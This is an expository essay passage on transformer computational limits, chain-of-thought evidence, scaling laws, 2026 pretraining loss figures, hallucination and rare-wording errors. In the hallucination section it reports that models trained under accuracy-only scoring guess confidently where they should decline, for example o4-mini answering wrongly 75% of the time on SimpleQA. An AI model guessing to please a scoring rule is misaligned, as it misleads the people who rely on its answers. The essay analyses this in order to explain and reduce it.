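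H(d + 1)p < n log n

H is the number of attention heads (attention operations that run side by side), d is the length of the vectors and p is the number of bits used to store each number. The left side limits how much information the heads can pass on, and the right side is roughly the information in one of the lists. The layer cannot fetch just the entry it needs, because the mother's name is available only at the end of the same step.

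A layer of the smallest GPT-2 has 12 heads and vectors of length 768. With 16-bit numbers, the left side is 147,648, so the theorem applies only if the lists have about 11,000 entries or more. Even then, a second layer can do the second look-up. We can infer little from the result about what a model with a hundred layers can do, but it explains why look-ups that depend on each other use up layers.

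| | Assumptions about the transformer | Unproved conjecture needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hahn, on parity | Fixed number of layers; particular forms of attention | None |
| Merrill and Sabharwal, on TC⁰ | Fixed number of layers; about log n bits per number | None for the theorem; one to conclude that swaps are too hard |
| Peng and colleagues, on two look-ups | One layer; long lists | None |

### Following five objects through swaps

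Five cups hold a coin, a key, a ring, a die and a button. Somebody swaps the contents of two cups at a time.

| | Cup 1 | Cup 2 | Cup 3 | Cup 4 | Cup 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | coin | key | ring | die | button |
| Swap 1 and 3 | ring | key | coin | die | button |
| Swap 3 and 4 | ring | key | die | coin | button |
| Swap 2 and 3 | ring | die | key | coin | button |
| Swap 1 and 5 | button | die | key | coin | ring |

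The order of the swaps matters, so counting them is not enough to find the coin. After the first two swaps the coin is in cup 4, but the same two swaps in the opposite order would put it in cup 3. A light switch is easier, because knowing whether the number of flips is odd is enough to tell whether the light is on.

Combining the swaps in pairs is faster than going through them one by one. Two neighbouring swaps combine into a single rearrangement, two of those combine into another, and so on. Five objects have only 120 arrangements, so each combination is a look-up in a fixed table. The depth still grows with the number of swaps, though slowly, because n swaps take log₂ n rounds, or about 10 rounds for a thousand swaps and 20 for a million.

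NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits with this kind of depth can solve using gates with two inputs. In the 1980s David Barrington proved that the five-object problem is as hard as any problem in NC¹, because a series of rearrangements of five objects can encode any such problem. So if circuits of constant depth could follow five objects through any number of swaps, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. Most complexity theorists believe they are different, but nobody has proved it.

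This argument works only with five or more objects. With four or fewer, the problem can be solved in a few stages that each require only counting, so it is in TC⁰.

The argument concerns inputs of unlimited length, so it doesn't show that any particular model must fail on an input that fits in its context window. Llama 3.1 405B has six layers for each of the 20 rounds that a million swaps require. If the model had learned the pairwise method, and six layers were enough for a round, it could work out the result of all the swaps in one pass.

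Small models do fail for lack of depth, though. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers, mostly with four layers, on a version of this problem that uses half of the 120 arrangements. Without intermediate steps, the models were accurate on short inputs but no better than chance on longer ones. Models with more layers handled longer inputs before they failed.

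The limit also depends on the transformer's design. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) reports that Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent design that some models combine with attention, can in principle follow any number of swaps if its parameters can take certain negative values. In training experiments, models with recurrent parts had limited success on long series of swaps, and transformers failed to learn even the lengths they were trained on.

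### Do the conjectures still stand?

In autumn 2026, AI systems settled many questions in complexity theory and showed that some beliefs researchers had relied on for years were false. One was the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which held that the number of steps needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with their size. Anthropic and OpenAI both refuted it in October, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports a simpler refutation from November.

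This undermines some theoretical work on transformers. In 2023, Josh Alman and Zhao Song argued that, in general, no algorithm can compute attention much faster than the usual method, because the running time must grow almost as fast as the square of the text's length. They assumed a stronger version of the hypothesis, which has also been refuted. Their conclusion could still be true, but it needs a different basis.

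The limits described above don't use that hypothesis. Three of them need no conjecture, and the swap argument needs only that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, from November 2026, still treats this as an assumption. That month's AI proofs don't seem to have brought a proof of it much closer. The most important was of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, and the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that it provides no technique for separating the traditional classes. But Lijie Chen and Roei Tell showed in 2019 that a better constant in a known type of bound would be enough to separate TC⁰ from NC¹, so a proof could come suddenly.

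The refutations are a reason to be slightly less confident in what most experts believe. Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the Exponential Time Hypothesis fell, then raised it to 96% after VP ≠ VNP (*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). A similar adjustment seems about right for TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. Even if the two classes are equal, the circuits for the swap problem might be far too large for a real transformer to imitate.

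### What writing out the steps adds

In the table of cups, each row depends only on the row above and one swap, so a model that writes the rows one at a time has little to compute at each step. It also runs through all its layers again for every token, so the number of sequential steps now grows with the length of the text it writes. In 2024, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that this removes the limit for a large class of problems. An idealised transformer can solve every problem in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in a reasonable number of steps, if the number of steps it writes may grow as any fixed power of the input length.

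What the model writes matters, as well as how much it writes. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves that meaningless filler tokens can help a transformer by giving it more room to compute in parallel. With enough of them, it can solve every problem in TC⁰. But filler adds no depth, so the model still cannot solve problems outside TC⁰.

He and colleagues tested this by erasing chains of thought. Small transformers that wrote a running result after every step solved a rearrangement problem at every tested length, from 8 to 128 steps. When the researchers erased the chain just before the answer, accuracy fell to one in 60, the same as guessing. Models did not solve the problem when they were trained to write fewer steps than it had. Reinforcement learning did not change the effect of erasing the chain.

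They also erased the chains of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on two sets of competition math problems, MATH-500 and AIME. Accuracy dropped by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of the chain didn't reduce accuracy, but shuffling its tokens reduced it as much as erasing the whole chain. This is good evidence that the models use what they write. It is weaker evidence that the problems need many sequential steps, because a model trained to answer after a chain may be bad at answering without one.

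Writing has costs. For a thousand swaps, the rows contain 5,000 objects, so the model needs at least 5,000 passes in sequence where a direct answer needs one. The user waits for them and pays for them. Each step is also a chance to make a mistake. If every step is right with probability q and the model never corrects itself, then

P(all n steps are right) = qⁿ

A model that is 99.9% accurate per step gets through a thousand steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. A system that can run code can use less computation, since a program of a few lines can track a million swaps exactly.

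### Multiplication and *Faith and Fate*

These theorems don't explain the failures found in the best-known experiments on multi-step problems. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested LLMs on multiplication, logic-grid puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. Without worked examples, GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time and two five-digit numbers almost never. When the researchers trained GPT-3 on a very large number of multiplications, it became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had seen but failed on larger ones. It still failed on larger problems when trained on written-out steps.

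Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models matched pieces of a problem to similar pieces in their training data instead of learning a general procedure. Their evidence was that correct answers were more common when the training data contained the same intermediate calculations. They also argued that errors must accumulate, so accuracy falls exponentially as problems grow.

However, multiplication is in TC⁰, so in theory a transformer with a fixed number of layers could compute it. The failures therefore reflect what the models had learned, not a limit on what transformers can compute.

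Reasoning models soon did much better. Yuntian Deng of the University of Waterloo found that GPT-4o struggled beyond four digits by four, while OpenAI's o1 was fairly accurate up to about nine by nine, and o3-mini, from early 2025, up to about 13 by 13. Accuracy still fell with length, as Dziri and colleagues predicted. But a prediction that accuracy must eventually fall gives little indication of the length at which it will, and that length increased greatly in less than a year.

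### The Tower of Hanoi and *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on four puzzles that get harder as pieces are added. In the Tower of Hanoi, one of the four, the player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

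On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and neither kind solved any of the hardest ones. As puzzles approached that difficulty, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had not reached their token limit. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

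Critics, including Alex Lawsen, raised several objections to the design:

- Some answers could not fit. Fifteen disks need 32,767 moves, which is more than 160,000 tokens at five tokens a move, and the models had a limit of 64,000.
- Some puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, six or more pairs of people cannot cross under the rules with a boat for three, but the researchers counted these cases as failures.
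- The models could solve large Hanoi puzzles when Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves instead of the moves themselves.

The objection about unsolvable puzzles is correct. The objection about length explains the failures at 15 disks but not those at around ten, since a ten-disk solution has 1,023 moves and fits easily. Writing a program is a different task, and a well-known one that models will have seen in training.

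The scoring explains more, because one wrong move made the whole answer wrong. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time, and never corrects itself, would solve 77% of puzzles with eight disks, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve. On a graph this looks like a sudden collapse in reasoning, even though the model's ability is the same throughout. The scoring does not explain the shorter chains of thought, which remain the paper's most interesting finding. The paper also had no human baseline, and few people would write out a thousand moves without a mistake.

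Later in 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves, without an error. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model. For each move, they gave it the strategy and the current position, asked several times, and accepted an answer once it led by enough votes. This shows that a system can complete a long solution if it catches errors as it goes, but not that the model can reason, because it did no planning.

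### The proofs of 2026

In 2022 Fortnow wrote that machine learning seemed to fail at simple arithmetic, such as multiplying large numbers, and was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits that he "failed to imagine" models finding the proofs themselves within five years. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 major open problems, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). In November, an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. That month OpenAI also proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how the number of steps needed to multiply large tables of numbers grows with their size, is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had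 not expected a lower bound of this kind to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

None of this contradicts the theorems, which limit what a transformer can do in one pass. A system that searches for a proof can write at length, try an approach and abandon it, and use an earlier result without deriving it again. Many of the proofs are also written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The formula qⁿ describes a system that never detects its mistakes, so it is a poor model of one that gets this kind of feedback.

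The proofs do count against a broader reading of the two earlier papers, that LLMs can only imitate reasoning they have seen, because nobody had seen a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proofs are less informative about reliability. OpenAI's AI solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received for the October release, which is extraordinary for major open problems but doesn't show how often a model will be right on a routine one. Some of the results also came from unreleased models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the model behind OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, was "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra".

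### How much of this concerns language?

Hahn also proved limits on matching nested brackets, which sound more relevant to language because clauses can nest in the same way. In "The nurse the hospital hired left", one clause sits inside another, and the reader must remember "the nurse" until its verb, "left". Grammar sets no maximum depth, but in a 2007 study of European languages, Fred Karlsson found that writers almost never go beyond three levels of this kind of nesting, and speakers rarely beyond one or two.

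The limit disappears when the nesting depth is bounded. Shunyu Yao and colleagues proved in 2021 that a transformer with D + 1 layers can check brackets nested up to D levels deep. Four layers are therefore enough for three levels, and even small LLMs have more than that.

People do badly beyond this depth too. The sentence that Murphy and colleagues gave ChatGPT, "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John", is incomplete because it has three subjects and only two verbs, but many readers don't notice. Edward Gibson and James Thomas reported in 1999 that English speakers found sentences missing a verb in this way about as acceptable as complete ones. Hahn points out a possible parallel with transformers, since some theories of human reading also say that people retrieve earlier chunks from memory instead of counting brackets.

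The similarity between people and transformers is more superficial with swaps. People lose track of the cups in a shell game because their attention slips or the swaps come too fast. They don't run out of sequential steps, since they can update their mental picture after every swap. With pencil and paper they can follow as many swaps as they like, much as a model can with a chain of thought.

Stories, instructions and contracts also describe things that change, and most of these changes are simpler than swaps. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* sorts such changes into four levels and tests models on each. Its examples come from code, and the story examples below are additions.

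| Kind of change | In code | In a story | Leading Gemini, Claude and GPT models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set once | let x = 4 | Ana was born in Lima | Good |
| Replaced by a new value | x = 4, later x = 2 | Ana moved the key from the drawer to the shelf | Good |
| Changed relative to its old value | x = x + 5 | Ana flipped the switch again | Much worse as the series gets longer |
| Exchanged with something else | (x, y) = (y, x) | Ana and Ben traded bags | Much worse as the series gets longer, and near zero on the hardest problems |

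Transformers should in theory be able to handle the third level, so the poor results there are another case of models not learning what their design allows. The test also goes up to 64,000 changes, and a model that wrote out the state after each one would need hundreds of thousands of tokens.

Everyday text probably consists mostly of the first two kinds of change, with an occasional trade of bags or seats. Most readers would lose track if characters in a novel exchanged identical suitcases fifty times. Computer programs, however, often run through long series of updates in which variables take their values from each other. The paper introducing the benchmark argues that many tasks with real code need more state tracking than current language models can do. Some legal drafting may need almost as much, such as a series of amendments that repeatedly renumbers the same clauses.

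Few of the language errors described earlier have this form. A reader needs two or three steps to see that two nurses who share a men's record must be men, and every model that wrote *sestry* had enough layers for that. Models don't guess at ambiguous requests because they lack depth, either. Claims about a whole novel are a more plausible case, because some depend on a long series of events.

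## Will more scale remove the remaining errors?

Few of the language errors described so far come from mathematical limits, so more parameters, text and computing power could in principle remove many of them. Models' average prediction error is still falling, and at OpenAI it has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. But the average over all text can fall while particular kinds of error persist, and invented facts and mistakes on unusual wording are well-studied examples.

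### A formula for prediction error

The *loss* that developers minimise in pretraining is the average of −log P over all the tokens the model has to predict. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted this scaling law to the results:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

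L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A and a determine how much loss comes from the model's limited size and how quickly it shrinks as the model grows. B and b do the same for limited data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, because some words can't be predicted with certainty, such as the name that follows "My sister's name is".

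The original constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) refitted the data and found significant errors in E and b. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) got similar corrected values. The table applies both sets of constants to Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens to test their findings.

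| | 2022 constants | 2026 refit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E, which remains at any scale | 1.69 | 1.817 |
| A/Nᵃ, from limited size | 0.083 | 0.082 |
| B/Dᵇ, from limited data | 0.163 | 0.074 |
| Chinchilla's loss L | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| L with ten times the parameters and tokens | 1.81 | 1.89 |

Training takes about 6ND operations, so the model in the last row needs 100 times as much computation as Chinchilla and lowers the loss by only about 0.1. The law was still useful to developers. Chinchilla used the same computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher and beat it with a quarter of the parameters, because it learned from about four times as much text. Van Duijn and colleagues note that GPT-3 and Gopher had only one or two training tokens per parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20.

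E is an extrapolation from models with at most about 16 billion parameters, so it may not be a hard limit. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* also finds that the formula fits the Chinchilla data less well than more flexible statistical methods do. Even a reader who understood every sentence perfectly couldn't guess the sister's name, so E doesn't measure misunderstanding.

### Why lower loss can leave an error in place

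Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on some skill, such as working out that two nurses must be men. A model that acquires the skill might raise the probability of the right token from 0.01 to 0.9. Its loss on that token falls by 4.5, but its average loss falls by only 0.00045. By the formula, a hundredfold increase in computation lowers the average by over 200 times that amount. A model's loss could therefore look the same whether or not it has the skill.

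A model can also get better at predicting text while getting worse at choosing an answer. If the probability of the right option rises from 0.2 to 0.3 while that of one wrong option rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the loss on the right option falls, but the model now picks the wrong one.

Finally, low loss means a model fits the text people have written, and that text includes mistakes and leaves out the obvious. This is one reason larger models did not do better at ranking improbable events above impossible ones that fit the topic.

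### OpenAI's loss in 2026

AI companies used to keep their loss figures secret. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's figures since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and argued that the industry should track progress by loss. Pachocki thinks most AI techniques only make use of intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data.

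overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The test data is code from OpenAI's codebase, which the models had not trained on. The typical probability of the right next token (its geometric mean) rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. These losses are below Chinchilla's E, but they aren't directly comparable with it because the data and tokenizers are different, and code is usually more predictable than prose.

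*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, by Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fits two straight lines to the record. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. METR puts the ratio at roughly four to ten, depending on how the lines are fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

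The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that much of this acceleration came from a backlog, because OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited all at once from two years of research and unused computing power. Anthropic's record offers some support for this. Its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is smaller, partly because Anthropic had made steadier progress before. Measurement problems are also possible. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. These doubts are more about how large the acceleration is than about whether loss is still falling.

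Capability has not followed loss closely, though. In *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) gives the losses alongside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The two companies measure loss on different data, so only losses from the same company are comparable.

| | Loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
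| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although their losses are almost the same. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards good answers. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored lower. Loss fell sharply in 2026 without a matching jump in the capability indexes. METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use a long chain of thought, which can raise scores with little change in loss.

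Neither column measures how often a model misreads a sentence. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's best internal model had a loss of 0.732 in November, and at the 2026 rate it would reach 0.70 in under three months. But nobody can predict which abilities will appear at which loss, or whether they will include asking for clarification when a request is ambiguous.

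### Have transformers reached a limit, and is scale enough?

The claim that scaled transformers have stopped improving was more plausible in 2025. In the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI's loss barely changed, and most of the company's progress came from post-training and reasoning models. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes the new figures as evidence that pretraining never hit a wall, and they make a general limit hard to defend. A critic can still argue that a specific weakness will persist, but now needs evidence about that weakness. Futrell and Mahowald warn linguists against the "As Good As It Gets Assumption", which treats the shortcomings of present models as limits in principle.

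However, the same evidence counts against the claim that scale alone is enough. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. This means getting more from the same computation through better data, designs or training methods. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since experiments and reinforcement learning use a lot of it.

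In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the contributions of data and training recipes to this progress. They trained small models with every combination of the public recipes and text collections of 2019 to 2025. By 2025, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient. They used at most 10¹⁹ operations per model, while Chinchilla used about 60,000 times as many, and they measured success on ten fairly easy benchmarks, so the ratio may be different for leading systems. Still, the result is a reminder that D in the scaling law counts tokens without regard to their quality.

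Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* links an earlier speed-up in capabilities to reasoning models, more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer, which all arrived within a few months of each other. One of its four measures, which allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no speed-up. Recent training has not focused on that set-up. Models seem to improve at the tasks developers train them for, which is more encouraging for known language errors than for errors nobody has noticed.

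### Why models invent facts

A *hallucination* is a plausible but false statement that a model produces, such as a wrong birthday for a real person. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) proves that ordinary pretraining leads to some hallucination, even if every statement in the training text is true.

They compare producing a statement with judging one. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and come from the training distribution, and half are random plausible errors. If v is the number of valid answers to a question and w the number of plausible wrong ones, then

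error rate in producing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − v/w − δ

The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the text. It tends to be small after pretraining because a mismatch would raise the loss.

The proof turns the model into a judge that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/w. This judge can make two kinds of mistake:

- It accepts a false statement. The model gives each such statement a probability above 1/w, so it will sometimes produce one.
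- It rejects a true statement. True statements below the threshold can account for at most v/w of the model's output. If the text contains more than that, a well-calibrated model must fill the difference with false statements that are also below the threshold.

The factor of 2 arises because each kind of mistake applies to only half of the test. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so v/w is about 0.003. If the best possible judge is wrong 10% of the time, a well-calibrated model produces a wrong date at least about 20% of the time.

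For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive a more concrete lower bound on the error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts seen once is a good estimate of how often the model will face one it has never seen, just as a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once has probably missed many others.

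Adding parameters doesn't help with facts that are missing from the training text. Adding text helps with the facts it repeats, but it also introduces new people whose birthdays appear only once. Despite the bound, a finished product can avoid hallucinating by looking up the date or answering "I don't know". Pretrained models rarely output that phrase because it is rare in their training text, but post-training can change that.

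Kalai and colleagues blame scoring for the fact that post-training hasn't changed it more. Of ten influential benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a model that is right with probability p expects p points from a guess and none from "I don't know", so it should always guess. Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for guessing is then

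p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, for instance, a wrong answer costs three points.

OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a set of deliberately hard factual questions, show how misleading accuracy can be:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

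The older model, o4-mini, answers more questions correctly than GPT-5-thinking-mini but also makes nearly three times as many errors. If each wrong answer lost one point, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

Errors are much rarer in ordinary use. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that, on typical ChatGPT prompts with web search available, 4.8% of GPT-5's answers in reasoning mode contained a major factual error, compared with 22% for o3. One answer in 21 is still too many for medical or legal advice that nobody checks.

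A model can also learn many more facts without getting better at declining questions it would get wrong. On AA-Omniscience, a test of specialist facts that the company Artificial Analysis released in November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro got 53% of questions right, the best result at the time. On the rest, it gave a wrong answer 88% of the time instead of declining, about the same rate as Gemini 2.5 Pro. It therefore gave wrong answers to roughly 41% of all questions. Newer models may do better on both measures.

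Guessing at facts resembles guessing at the meaning of an ambiguous request, and more scale does little to discourage either if the scoring rule stays the same.

### Rare wording and rare tasks

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Tom McCoy and four co-authors looked for errors they would expect from a system trained to predict text. They asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The procedure is the same whatever the message says, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words and only 13% when it was improbable.

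A likely explanation has the same form as the translation formula of the 1990s:

P(answer | message) is proportional to P(message | answer) × P(answer)

When the model's decoding of a letter is uncertain, the second factor makes it more likely to output a familiar sentence. This often helps, much as familiarity helps a reader understand a word despite a typing error, but it causes mistakes when the right answer is unusual.

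Chain of thought reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), which McCoy co-wrote, tested GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 on the same kind of cipher. When GPT-4 wrote out its steps, its accuracy still ranged from 26% to 70% depending on how probable the answer was. The Decoder's *Language models use a probabilistic version of genuine reasoning* explains that accuracy also depended on how often a particular shift occurs in real text and how many steps were needed to decode each letter. The models were therefore doing more than recalling answers, but they did not carry out the procedure reliably.

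In an October 2024 follow-up, McCoy and colleagues repeated their tests on OpenAI's reasoning model o1. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of familiar tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. On the cipher, its accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also used more tokens on improbable answers.

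The effect also appears outside puzzles. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) cites studies in which models did better on test items whose words were more common in the models' training text. Rare words often come with harder questions, so these correlations are weaker evidence than the cipher, which keeps the procedure fixed and varies the answer.

More training should make this kind of error less common. As a model becomes more certain of each step, the familiarity of the answer matters less, and a system that runs code can decode any such cipher exactly. But some wordings will always be rarer than others, including correct translations that avoid the usual word for "nurse". The o1 results are two years old, so they show that the bias survived the first round of reasoning training but don't show whether it affects the newest models as much.

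### How much language does a learner need?

The organisers of BabyLM, an annual contest for training language models on little data, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Qwen2.5 was trained on 18 trillion tokens, or perhaps 14 trillion words, which is over 100,000 times as many. But the model is meant to learn far more than a 13-year-old knows, such as the tax laws of many countries and how to write in dozens of languages.

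BabyLM makes the comparison fairer by limiting the training text to 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter version, and testing mainly grammar and sentence comprehension. In the first round, in 2023, the winning models outperformed some trained on trillions of words. Many teams tried presenting simple text before harder text, as parents are thought to do, but mostly gained little. The 2024 winner was a hybrid that learned both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. Adding pictures did not easily substitute for a child's experience, since no entry in the track that combined text with images beat the organisers' baseline models.

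The contest shows that a network can learn much of English grammar from about as much text as a person learns from, which weakens the objection that language models need vast amounts of data to do so. Futrell and Mahowald similarly reply that models train on vast amounts of data only "sometimes". But many entries went over the same text repeatedly, and in 2024 scores rose strongly with the amount of computation used. In 2025 the organisers limited models to ten passes over the text and added a track for learning through interaction with another model. High grammar scores also don't mean that these small models can translate or converse well.

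LLMs therefore probably use much of their extra text to learn facts, styles and rare expressions. No learner, however efficient, can work out a birthday it has never come across. Children learn grammar and ordinary word meanings from far less language, though they also see what people are talking about and get answers to their questions.

Whether this inefficiency counts against "solved" depends on the standard. It doesn't count against task performance, because a patient who needs a leaflet translated into German has no reason to care how much German the system has read. It also doesn't make a system unreliable in a language with plenty of text. It does matter if the standard is explaining how people acquire language, because a method that needs far more input than a child gets is at best an incomplete account of what the child does.

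It also matters in practice for low-resource languages, where developers cannot make up for inefficient learning by adding more text.
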